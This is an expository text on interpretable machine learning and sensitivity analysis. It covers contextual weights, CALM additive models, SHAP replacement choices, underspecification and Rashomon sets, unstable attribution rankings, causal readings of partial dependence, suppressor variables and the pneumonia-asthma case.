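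| Weight on dose | Weight on type | Output | Extra terms in the slope for dose | Slope for dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| type = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | dose = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −type = −1 | 2 × dose = 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

The slope is 1 in all three versions, but a reader of the second would conclude that dose has no effect, and a reader of the third that it lowers the output. Collecting more data would not help determine which weights are right, because the three versions are the same function.

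*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) shows that even when the true relationship is linear, the wrong weights can give the correct output. If the true output is x₁ + 3x₂, then at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4 the weights 7 and 0 give the correct output of 14, just as 1 and 3 do.

They also found the problem in a trained network whose intercept varies with the inputs as well. The true function was 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus noise, and the network's error on new data was 0.0115, close to the lowest possible value of 0.0100. In the test case they examined, the true slopes were 0.67 and 0.90, but the network's weights were −0.005 and 0.009, so nearly the whole prediction came from the intercept. A network with a different internal design had weights of 0.49 and 0.70 in the same case, so the size of the error in the weights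 depends on design details unrelated to the data.

### Penalties and which weights they favour

During training, a penalty can make some of the equivalent versions more likely than others. Liu and Wang use the lasso penalty, which grows with the sum of the absolute weights. In the table above, this sum is 1 for the first version, 0.5 for the second and 2 for the third, so the lasso favours the second version, which gives dose no weight. In general, it favours inputs with large values, because they need only small weights. Liu and Wang suspect this is why two marks known to accompany open chromatin scored low in their data, as both had weak signals.

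Their own remedy, the utopia penalty, instead favours equal context weights, because it adds to the training error the cosine distance between those weights and a list of ones. Equal weights are no closer to the inputs' effects. For dose 0.5 and type +1, the equal weights that give the right output are 1/3 each. For dose −0.5 and type +1, they are −1 each, even though raising the dose raises the output.

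The penalty still helps show how many different answers fit the data. The analyst raises it in steps until accuracy falls below a chosen tolerance, and watches how the contributions change. Liu and Wang accepted a one-percentage-point drop in the model's recall of the most open 1% of sites. Within that limit, the contribution of the leading mark, H2A.Z, fell and those of other marks rose.

Liu and Wang also trained the model five times with the lasso penalty and compared the average contributions of the marks. At open sites the runs agreed almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.991, where 1 is identical. Over the whole dataset the similarity was only 0.262. Liu and Wang attribute the low figure to the many closed sites, where all signals are weak and many sets of weights predict "closed" equally well. That explanation is plausible. But the agreement at open sites doesn't prove that the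 weights there are the only good ones, because all five runs used the same penalty, and a different penalty changed the contributions at those same sites.

### Making the weights match the slopes

A more direct approach penalises any difference between weights and slopes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, do this with networks of the form θ₁(x)x₁ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ. They minimise

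prediction error + λ × ‖slopes of the output − θ(x)‖

A large penalty weight λ makes the network behave, near each case, like the linear model it displays. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.1% without the penalty to 98.7% at its strongest setting. On other data, a moderate penalty sometimes improved accuracy. The networks can also replace raw inputs with broader features, such as strokes instead of pixels, and the weights then describe the effects of those features.

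In a weighted sum with a constant intercept, the weights can equal the slopes everywhere only if the output changes linearly along every straight line from the origin. Dose × type does not meet this condition, since doubling both inputs quadruples the output. Its slope is type with respect to dose, and dose with respect to type. Using these slopes as weights would give dose × type + type × dose, twice the correct output. For dose 0.5 and type +1, the slopes are 1 and 0.5, but the closest weights that give the correct output are 0.8 and 0.1. With this design, strengthening the penalty must therefore eventually reduce accuracy whenever the inputs interact in this way.

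An intercept that varies with the inputs removes the conflict. In this example, it would be −dose × type, which cancels the double counting. But an intercept that can vary may also absorb the whole prediction, as it did in Hammer and colleagues' network. LocalGLMnet, a network by Ronald Richman and Mario Wüthrich (2023) that Zakrisson and Lindholm rebuild with trees, prevents this by keeping the intercept constant, but all three versions in the table remain possible. Zakrisson and Lindholm report that their method recovers the true coefficient functions, apart from noise, if the data come from such a model. This requires a single set of true functions, but there are many when the context inputs are the same as the explained inputs.

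Hammer and colleagues keep the free intercept and add a penalty. For each case, they create artificial neighbours by moving part of the way towards other cases with a similar outcome. The penalty pushes the linear model generated for the original case to predict the full network's outputs for those neighbours. Unlike a penalty on slopes, it does not require second derivatives, and it measures behaviour over a neighbourhood instead of at a single point. Where the weights had collapsed, they rose to 0.66 and 0.91, very close to the true slopes of 0.67 and 0.90, and the error barely changed, from 0.0115 to 0.0118. With the other internal design, the first weight was still only 0.57.

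An easy check for any such network is to compare its weights with the effects of small changes in its inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a different test, in which they set a weight to zero and measure how much the prediction drops, but this can miss an input that acts through the other weights. In the first version in the table, the weight on type is already zero, so the test shows no influence from type, even though type determines the sign of the output.

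### Keeping context and explained inputs apart

The slope has extra terms because the same inputs appear both inside and outside the weights. If the weights depend only on z, and z shares no inputs with x, changing xⱼ doesn't change any weight, so the slope equals the coefficient bⱼ(z). With type as context and dose as the explained input, the model is b(type) × dose, and only b(type) = type fits the data. Thompson and colleagues object to models that mix context inputs with explained inputs because the result is hard to interpret.

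The contextual lasso uses a network to turn the context into coefficients. The next layer moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount and sets the small ones to exactly zero. This shrinkage limits the average size of the coefficients over all cases, so some contexts can have many inputs with nonzero coefficients and others none.

Thompson and colleagues tested the contextual lasso on energy readings from a house in Belgium. The model's inputs were 25 temperature, humidity and weather measurements, whose coefficients could vary with the month, weekday, hour and whether it was a weekend. Its error was 0.356 times that of a model that always predicts the same value, compared with 0.433 for a deep network and 0.690 for the ordinary lasso. It used 2.8 of the 25 inputs on average, and typically none between 10 pm and 6 am. Thompson and colleagues suggest that little happens in the house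 at night, so the measurements provide no useful information beyond the time of day.

The contextual lasso did even better on voice recordings from 42 people with Parkinson's disease, with an error of 0.113 compared with 0.367 for the deep network. It used age and sex as context, and one vocal measure had no influence at age 70 but mattered at 75. This example is less convincing because Thompson and colleagues divided the recordings at random, so the same patients appear in the training and test data. Among 42 people, age and sex nearly identify individuals, so the change between 70 and 75 may reflect differences between a few patients.

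Separating the inputs means that context inputs get no coefficients, so the model shows the effect of dose but not of type. Each explained input also has a linear effect within a context, unless the analyst replaces it with a set of curves, as Thompson and colleagues did for the vocal measures. Someone has to decide which inputs to explain and which to use as context. Thompson and colleagues know of no general rule, but they advise treating an input as explained if its exact effect matters, and as context if it mainly changes how other inputs act.

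### Additive models with pairwise terms

Statisticians call a model that adds up one curve per input a generalized additive model, or GAM. Adding a surface for some pairs of inputs lets it represent interactions as well:

output = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₖ(xₖ) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum gives the log-odds. A heat map can show each surface, with colour indicating how much the pair of inputs adds to the output. The product of dose and type needs only one surface and no curves.

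A pairwise model is harder to read when an input belongs to several pairs. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* gives the example of a pairwise model of hourly bike rentals, in which the hour has a curve and seven surfaces. To find how the prediction changes between 8 and 10 am on a particular day, the reader has to look up two values in each of the eight plots and add up the differences. The result is exact, and a computer can calculate it instantly, but few people could do so by eye.

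### One curve per input and region

The same paper proposes CALM, short for conditionally additive local models, which replaces the surfaces with several curves per input. Each curve applies in a region defined by simple conditions on other inputs:

output = b₀ + f₁ʳ(x₁) + … + fₖʳ(xₖ)

The letter r stands for the region the case falls into, and each input has its own regions. With the default settings, a region has at most two conditions, so an input has at most four curves. For dose times type, CALM needs the same two lines for dose that REPID found, one for each type.

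Training begins with an accurate but opaque model, by default XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. The algorithm splits the cases wherever this model's individual curves differ in shape, much as REPID does. It then discards redundant splits. For example, splitting the dose curves by type and the type curves by dose would describe the same interaction twice, so the algorithm keeps only one of these splits. Finally, it fits the curves to the original data. The opaque model only helps to choose the regions, but CALM can't find an interaction the opaque model missed.

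In the bike data, CALM fits one curve for the hour on working days and another on days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. Moving from 8 to 10 am lowers the prediction by 353 on every working day and raises it by 134 on every day off. In the pairwise model, the same move lowers the prediction by between 257 and 430 on most working days, depending on the other inputs. CALM's description of the effect is simpler, but the pairwise model predicts these data better, so some of the variation that CALM leaves out is probably real.

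CALM has a version of the extra terms. The curves for temperature and year both change between 6 and 7 am, in temperature's case because it matters by day and hardly at all at night. Moving the hour from 6 to 7 therefore changes the prediction by more than the hour's own curve shows. CALM marks the place with a dotted line and gives the range of this hidden jump, here 36 to 334 rentals. In the dose and type example, the plot for type would be flat, with a hidden jump between −2 and 2. A range is less precise than a single number, but it shows the reader that type can affect the prediction, which a context weight of zero does not.

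### How CALM performed

CALM's developers compared it with other models on 24 real datasets and counted a difference only if it was larger than the variation between repeated splits of the data.

| CALM compared with | 14 datasets with numerical outcomes | 10 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model without interactions | better on 8, level on 6 | better on 3, level on 7 |
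| Additive model with pairwise surfaces | better on 1, level on 5, worse on 8 | level on 7, worse on 3 |
| XGBoost | better or level on 3, worse on 11 | better or level on 6, worse on 4 |

CALM typically closed about a third of the gap between the simple additive model and XGBoost. It added about eight curves to the simple model, while the pairwise model added about fifteen surfaces. Using three conditions per region instead of two increased the share of the gap CALM closed for numerical outcomes from 37% to 49%, but roughly doubled the number of interactions.

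CALM does better than the pairwise model when three inputs interact through thresholds, explaining 99% of the variance in one such simulation, compared with 71%. When two inputs interacted smoothly, CALM explained slightly less than the pairwise model (96% against 97%) because it approximates gradual change with steps.

The developers also checked whether CALM finds the same structure when the data change a little. They fitted it five times per dataset, each time on a different 80% of the cases. For 71% of the inputs, all five fits had the same conditions or all five had none. For the other inputs, conclusions drawn from the conditions may rest on an accident of the sample.

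In an online readability test, 25 people answered questions about how changing the hour would affect the predicted number of rentals, once with CALM's curves and once with the pairwise model's plots. They got 54% right with CALM and 34% with the pairwise model. The test did not balance the order of the two models across participants, so practice may account for some of the difference. The 13 participants who rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning got 65% right with CALM and 31% with the pairwise model, which implies roughly 42% and 37% for the other 12. CALM's curves therefore seem to have helped mainly people with training.

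### Does readability cost accuracy?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should use readable models for important decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) summarise her case in their review, *Interpretability and Explainability*. A later explanation may not reflect what the model does, and in many datasets the trade-off between accuracy and readability may not exist. Rudin and colleagues have built readable models to support this argument, such as short lists of if-then rules ordered from highest to lowest risk, and medical scores that add a few whole numbers. Marcinkevičs and Vogt also cite a pneumonia study in which additive models with pairwise terms predicted as well as opaque ones.

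The misleading attribution scores in tests by Bilodeau, Clark and their colleagues support the first half of this argument. The second half depends on the data. Hammer and colleagues compared seven models on seven datasets with categorical outcomes. Plain logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.820, and CatBoost, an opaque method that combines many trees, had 0.829. Logistic regression was the best model for predicting who would donate blood. Their own network, with its penalty for better weights, averaged 0.818, so its context weights offered no gain in accuracy over fixed coefficients on these data. But two of the seven datasets have 800 or more inputs, and nobody can usefully read a logistic regression of that size.

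The CALM results are less favourable to Rudin. XGBoost was more accurate on 11 of the 14 datasets with numerical outcomes, and the developers attribute the gap to CALM's restriction to one-dimensional curves. They did not tune any model to the individual datasets, so it is hard to know how large the gap would be between well-tuned versions. XGBoost did better on only 4 of the 10 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. One possible reason is that a readable model can be somewhat wrong about a probability and still classify the case correctly.

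Results in which a readable model beats a neural network need some care. The contextual lasso outperformed neural networks, but Thompson and colleagues did not compare it with a method like XGBoost, which often performs better on tabular data. In *Neural Network Models for Contextual Regression*, Kiatsupaibul and Chansiripas (2026) simulated data with three contexts and a different straight line in each. Their network, which handles context separately, had a lower average error than a plain network with the same number of parameters (37). A plain network with 67 parameters was more accurate than either, even though the contextual network was designed for data with exactly this structure.

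Readable models are therefore sometimes less accurate. The loss is often negligible for yes-or-no outcomes in ordinary tables, and larger for numerical outcomes with many interactions. It can be very large for data such as histone marks along the genome, where the best linear model reached a correlation of 0.614 and the networks more than 0.8. Contextual regression avoided that loss, but only by using weights that do not measure the inputs' effects.

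An analyst can measure how much accuracy a readable model loses on a particular problem by training a strong opaque model alongside it and comparing their errors on new cases. If the difference is no larger than the variation between repeated splits, there is little reason to accept an opaque model. If it is larger, the analyst can look at where the readable model does worse. In the bike data, allowing six conditions per region instead of two raised the share of the gap that CALM closed from 62% to 85%, but it also raised the number of interactions to read from five to about ten.

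## Judging how far a sensitivity result reaches beyond the model

Whether an analyst measures the effects of an opaque model or reads them off a transparent one, the numbers describe that one model. Reports usually claim more. "A higher dose raises the risk" can mean that the model's output rises in one case, that it rises across a population, that it would rise in any model that predicts equally well, or that patients who take more of the drug really do worse. These claims need different evidence:

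| Claim | Extra evidence needed | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model behaves this way in this case | Access to the model | Run it on the original and the changed case | The output does not change as reported |
| It does so across this population | Cases that represent the population, and the spread of effects | Measure again on new cases and within groups | The effect changes sign between groups, or many changed cases resemble nothing in the data |
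| Every equally good model does so | Other models with the same accuracy | Retrain, also with other types of model, and measure again | The effect changes while the accuracy does not |
| The world behaves this way | Knowledge of what causes what, ideally an experiment | Change the input in the world, or check for common causes | The experiment disagrees, or a plausible common cause is missing |

Models can agree on an input's effect and still be wrong about the world, because they may all have learned from data that omits the same cause. Disagreement is more informative, because if equally accurate models give different effects, at least one is wrong about the world, though their accuracy does not show which.

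### Cases that never occur

When type always equals the sign of dose, combining one case's type with another case's dose gives a pair that never occurs about half the time, and the data never tested the model's output there. SHAP scores depend on these untested outputs if the replacement values come from the whole dataset, but not if they come only from similar cases, meaning those that share the values the analyst has kept. The table compares the two choices for a case with dose 0.8 and type +1, under two models that fit these data identically:

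| Model | Replacement values from | Score of dose | Score of type |
|---|---|---|---|
| dose × type | whole dataset | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| absolute value of dose | whole dataset | 0.30 | 0 |
| either model | similar cases | 0.30 | 0 |

Replacing an input's value with one drawn from the whole dataset distinguishes the two models, but only by running them on impossible cases. If the replacement values come from similar cases instead, the models are tested only on inputs where they agree, so their scores must be the same. The score for type is therefore zero, even in the model that multiplies by it.

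### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about which replacement to use. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend drawing it from the whole dataset for almost every purpose, because the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer drawing it from similar cases for risk management, because off-data combinations can produce implausibly large scores when inputs are highly correlated. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on whether the question is about the model or about the process behind the data.

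An applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan is asking about the model. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on peer-to-peer loans, ranked each applicant's inputs by score, and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the dataset average. Following the whole-dataset scores reduced the predicted log-odds of default far more than following the other scores did. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the whole-dataset score is exactly the change from moving an input to its average.

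Their other example uses the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of these genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso, which tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the others. Scores based on similar cases recovered more of the 40 genes than whole-dataset scores did, because they give some credit to the dropped genes. Whole-dataset scores did about as well when the model was an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the similar-case scores took six hours.

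A small calculation shows how the credit moves. Suppose the model is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, every input is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the case has the value 1 for all three. The whole-dataset scores are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of ρ, the similar-case scores are

score of x₂ = 2 + ρ/2

score of x₃ = 3 − ρ/2

At a correlation of 0.8 these are 2.4 and 2.6, although the model's coefficients have not changed. In a linear model of five-year mortality, Chen and colleagues even found that body-mass index received credit although the model did not include it. Such credit can help an auditor find out whether a model depends indirectly on an excluded input such as ethnicity, but a reader who takes the scores as a list of the inputs the model uses will be wrong.

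*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) offers a compromise that breaks the link between inputs but avoids absurd cases by using only combinations close to the data. Like any method that stays close to the data, it cannot distinguish dose × type from the absolute value of dose. An analyst can still compute both kinds of score. If they are close, the choice between them hardly matters. A large gap is due to correlated inputs, and the analyst then has to say what the chosen score measures.

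### Equally good models with different effects

At a dose of 0.5, switching the type from +1 to −1 moves the output of dose × type from 0.5 to −0.5 and leaves the absolute value of dose at 0.5. Mixtures of the two fit the data just as well:

output = w × dose × type + (1 − w) × absolute value of dose

This formula gives the right output in every case that occurs, whatever the value of w, but switching the type at a dose of 0.5 changes the output by −w. The data therefore provide no information about the effect of changing type alone. The slope for dose at that point is +1 for every w, because a small change in dose leads to another case that occurs. Effects of changes that occur in the data tend to hold across models. Model multiplicity is a much bigger problem for changes that never occur in the data, because their estimated effects depend on which model the analyst happened to get.

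D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights, then determine which model the procedure returns.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data can determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day. But the peak depends on β × D. In the first case this product is 3, and about 30% of the population is infected at the peak. In the second it is 1.4,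 and about 4.5% is infected at the peak. In their own simulation, D'Amour and colleagues found peaks orders of magnitude apart.

Large networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

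Another of their experiments measures an input's effect directly. They trained 100 language models to rate how similar two sentences are, then measured how much the rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" changed when "man" replaced "woman". They repeated this for many professions and correlated the changes with the share of women in each. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, although their test scores were all between 0.87 and 0.90, so measuring the effect of gender in one of these models would reveal little about the others.

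The same approach works for any sensitivity result. The analyst retrains the model several times, changing only something that should not matter, such as the random seed, then checks that the accuracy stays the same and measures the effect in each version. A wide spread shows that the effect is specific to individual models. A narrow spread is weaker evidence that the effect extends beyond them, because different seeds explore only a small part of the range of models the data allow. D'Amour and colleagues regard the method as conservative for this reason.

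### Sets of equally good models

Researchers can sometimes study all the good models instead of a handful. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) gives the usual definition of a Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories:

Rashomon set = all models in a class whose average error is within ε of the best model's error

The analyst measures an input's importance in every good model in the class and reports the range. If the lowest value is clearly above zero, all of these models rely on the input. According to *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025), researchers can now compute or approximate sets of good models for decision trees, risk scores, additive models and one type of neural network.

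The best model can be a poor guide to the other models that perform nearly as well. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranks inputs by how much worse the trees perform without them, and compares the ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from 10,000 near-best trees. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

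| Dataset | Best tree against 10,000 trees | Best 100 trees against 10,000 trees |
|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| anneal | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| bank | −0.22 | 0.64 |

A hundred decision trees give a much better picture of an input's importance than one, but they don't show how important it is to other types of model. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) builds sets that mix boosted trees, neural networks and other types. For one input, most of the plain decision trees had an importance near zero or near one, while importances in the mixed set clustered between 0.25 and 0.6. So a result about "every good model" covers only the types of model that researchers tried, and it depends on the tolerance ε they chose for counting a model as good.

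### Why correlated inputs have no complete ranking

Many reports end with a ranking of inputs. *The Attribution Impossibility*, by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, shows that such a ranking cannot have three properties at once when inputs are collinear, meaning strongly correlated:

- Faithful: if an input is more important than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every equally good model.
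- Complete: the ranking orders every pair of inputs, without ties. (This has nothing to do with the property of SHAP scores that has the same name.)

To prove this, suppose x₁ and x₂ are nearly copies of each other, model A outputs x₁, and model B outputs x₂. A complete ranking must put one of them higher, say x₁, and a stable ranking does so for both models. But x₂ is more important in model B, so the ranking is not faithful to B. If x₂ comes first instead, the ranking is not faithful to A.

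The theorem assumes that equally good models can rank the two inputs in opposite orders. Correlation alone does not ensure this. If one input carries much more information of its own, all good models may rank it higher, and then a single ranking can have all three properties. The assumption holds if the two inputs are interchangeable in the data and training treats them the same way, apart from random variation.

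Boosted trees make the problem worse. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes how the first tree splits on one of several correlated inputs more or less by accident. Each later tree fits what the earlier ones left unexplained, which favours the input used first. That input then gets most of the importance, and a different random seed can change which input it is. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

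### Averaging over models and what it costs

The remedy in both papers, DASH, is to train, say, 25 models independently, compute the average size of each input's SHAP scores in each model, and then average across the models. Inputs with interchangeable roles receive about equal scores, so the analyst reports a tie and gives up completeness. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* finds that plain retraining with new seeds also restores stability, so the independence of the models matters more than the details of the method.

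In simulated data, the order of two correlated inputs flipped between repetitions 16% to 19% of the time with one model and 3% to 4% of the time with DASH. That is a large improvement, but well short of the "below 1%" that the summary of *The Attribution Impossibility* promises for 25 models. Close pairs need many more. To limit the risk of a wrong order to 5%, the number of models must be at least

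2.71 × (standard deviation of the difference in importance / average difference in importance)²

For the least stable pair in a breast cancer dataset, the average difference is about 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula requires 120 models. With 25 models, the pair still flipped 29.8% of the time.

A tie between two inputs describes the collection of models and may hide what one of them does. If a bank's model relies on income and ignores the debt ratio, a refused applicant needs to know that, even if training with another seed would have produced a model that does the reverse. For a model in use, the right ranking to report is the one faithful to that model, with a warning that retraining may change it.

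Averaging effects over models has the same weakness as averaging them over contexts. Switching the type at a dose of 0.5 changes the output by −1 in one of the two models and by 0 in the other, so the average of −0.5 is wrong for both. A report should give the spread across models alongside the average, as it should for contexts.

### When a partial dependence curve has a causal reading

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, start from a coincidence. Partial dependence is the same calculation as Judea Pearl's back-door adjustment, a formula for estimating causal effects without an experiment:

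average outcome if someone sets the input to x = average, over the other inputs, of E[outcome | input = x, other inputs]

The curve therefore estimates a causal effect if the model predicts the expected outcome well and the other inputs meet the back-door criterion. This criterion uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. It requires that none of the other inputs be a consequence of the input of interest, and that they block every back-door path between that input and the outcome. A back-door path is one that starts with an arrow pointing into the input of interest. Roughly, each such path represents a common cause. The data must also contain the relevant values of the input in every context, or the curve will depend on predictions for combinations of inputs absent from the data.

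Zhao and Hastie apply this to house prices and air pollution in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that pollution does not cause any of the other inputs, such as crime or distance to the centre, and that these inputs block all back-door paths. In three different models, predicted prices hardly change with pollution until it reaches about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from something unmeasured. They are right to be cautious, because all three models were trained on the same inputs, so comparing them cannot show whether an important input is missing.

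If a model leaves out a common cause, a back-door path stays open, which is called confounding. In the flu example, leaving out old age changed the coefficient of vaccination from −2 to +1.

Including a consequence of the input in the model causes a different error. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an hour of exercise lowers blood pressure by 1 point directly and also lowers body weight by 2 kg, and that each kilogram lost lowers blood pressure by another half point. The total effect is −2 points. But a model that includes weight gives a partial dependence slope of −1, because the analyst keeps everyone's weight fixed. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence curves show this direct effect. It also proposes other curves for the total effect, but drawing them requires a causal model of how the inputs influence one another.

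*A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) points out that observational data alone can neither verify nor refute the back-door criterion, so collecting more of it cannot confirm the causal diagram. The paper suggests trusting effects on which several estimation methods agree. Agreement guards against estimation errors, but not against a common cause missing from the data, because none of the methods can account for it.

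### Suppressor variables

A model can also need an input that is unrelated to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives a minimal example, in which x₂ is independent of the outcome and x₁ = outcome − x₂. The best model is x₁ + x₂, which recovers the outcome with a coefficient of 1 for x₂. An input like x₂ is called a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove noise from another input.

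Suppose the outcome is 3 and x₂ is 1, so x₁ is 2. If the analyst raises x₂ to 2 in the model and keeps x₁ fixed, the output rises from 3 to 4. If x₂ rises to 2 in the world, x₁ falls to 1, and the output and the outcome both stay at 3. The effect of +1 therefore holds only in the model. Attribution scores, partial dependence curves, permutation importance and proposed changes to a case all have this problem.

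Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a more realistic case. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test, and

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the others, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. For a glucose reading of 125, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities:

| Carbohydrates at breakfast | Probability of diabetes |
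|---|---|
| 20 | 96% |
| 60 | 3% |
| 100 | less than 0.1% |

The model is right to lower the probability of diabetes, since a large breakfast explains the high glucose reading. But a researcher who interprets this effect as causal would wrongly conclude that carbohydrates protect against diabetes. Glucose is a collider, a variable with two causes in the data (here, carbohydrates and diabetes), and holding it fixed creates an association between causes that are otherwise independent. Adding inputs therefore does not always make a causal interpretation safer.

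One test for a suppressor checks whether the input is associated with the outcome on its own. Breakfast is not, so the test works here, but it would also wrongly rule out dose in the original dose and type example, where the average output is the same at every dose. Martin and Haufe instead compute scores in which the analyst sets the other inputs by intervention rather than observing them. Breakfast's score then falls to zero, but only because they supply the causal diagram.

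### Comparing two populations

Analysts often use the effects of inputs to explain why two groups have different outcomes. For example, one hospital may have lower mortality than another because its patients are healthier or because its care is better. For linear models, economists use the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which divides the difference in average outcomes into a part due to different inputs and a part due to differences in how inputs relate to the outcome. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) shows that using accumulated local effects to extend this method to nonlinear models can attribute parts of the difference to the wrong source.

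Suppose the output equals dose × type in two hospitals, where type is +1 or −1 and independent of dose. In hospital A, both types are equally common and the average dose is 0.4. In hospital B, three quarters of the patients are of type +1 and the average dose is 0. The accumulated local effects curve for dose is flat in A and has a slope of 0.5 in B, so dose seems to work only in B. Averaged over A's patients, the two curves differ by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A decomposition based on this average attributes the 0.2 to a difference in how dose acts, but dose acts the same way in both hospitals and only the patients differ.

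The interaction between dose and type is assigned an equal and opposite −0.2. The total for changed relationships is therefore zero, which is correct, but its breakdown by input is wrong, and a manager would act on the breakdown. Functional ANOVA, which splits a model into an average, single-input curves and interactions, can fail even when the output is x₁ + x₂ and the populations differ only in the average of x₁.

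This happens because both methods compute their curves from each population's own inputs. Quintero and colleagues prove that a decomposition that does not depend on the input distribution avoids the error. An analyst can therefore compare the hospitals by fitting a model in each and running both models on the same patients. If the outputs agree, the relationship is the same, even if the two averaged curves differ.

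### A checklist for reviewing an analysis

1. Find the strongest sentence in the conclusions and decide whether it is about one case, a population, every good model or the world. Words such as "drives", "reduces" and "protects" usually make it a claim about the world.
2. Check how the analyst changed or removed inputs, and where the replacement values came from. Ask how many of the changed cases have close neighbours in the training data.
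3. Look for the correlations between inputs. If two of them always move together, accept a statement about the pair and question any statement about one of them.
4. Ask for the spread of effects behind each average, both across cases and across retrained models. One model with one seed supports claims about that model only.
5. Treat the order of correlated inputs in a ranking as unknown until it has survived retraining. If the ranking comes from averaged models, ask whether it also describes the model in use.
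6. For a causal claim, ask for the diagram. Check whether any other input is a consequence of the one in question, then name a common cause that the data lack and ask how strong it would have to be to produce the result.
7. If an input's effect is surprising, ask whether the model could be using it to correct another input, as with breakfast and glucose.
8. If the analysis compares groups, ask whether the analyst ran the groups' models on the same cases.

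## What trust requires in medicine

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One model, a set of if-then rules, included a rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average.

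### A correct prediction and a dangerous recommendation

The rule that asthmatics are less likely to die of pneumonia was accurate as a prediction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, that 6% of asthmatics die with intensive care, and that 25% of asthmatics would die at home. A model that gives asthmatics a risk of 6% is correct as long as doctors keep treating them the same way. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, asthmatics lose intensive care and their risk rises to 25%. The effect of asthma in the model combines the harm from the disease with the benefit of the treatment asthmatics receive, but doctors deciding whom to admit need an estimate of the harm alone.

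Tests on new patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those patients received the same care. A model that treated asthma as dangerous would have scored worse on those tests.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset their AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression to use on patients. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem in a network, such as retraining it on data without asthmatics. But the network might have learned other patterns of the same kind, and they had no good way to find them.

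Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and fitted an additive model with pairwise terms. Its AUROC was 0.858, slightly above boosted trees (0.849), a random forest (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). Its graphs again showed asthma lowering the predicted risk, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did the same. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care. The rules from the 1990s had not included chest pain, but in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, the researchers write that they believe the old neural network had learned that pattern without anyone noticing. Reading one model is therefore not a reliable way to check another, even if both learned from the same patients.

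### Repairing the model

In an additive model, an expert can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not change the average risk score. Removing asthma from the inputs and retraining the model is less safe, because correlated inputs such as wheezing may take over part of its effect.

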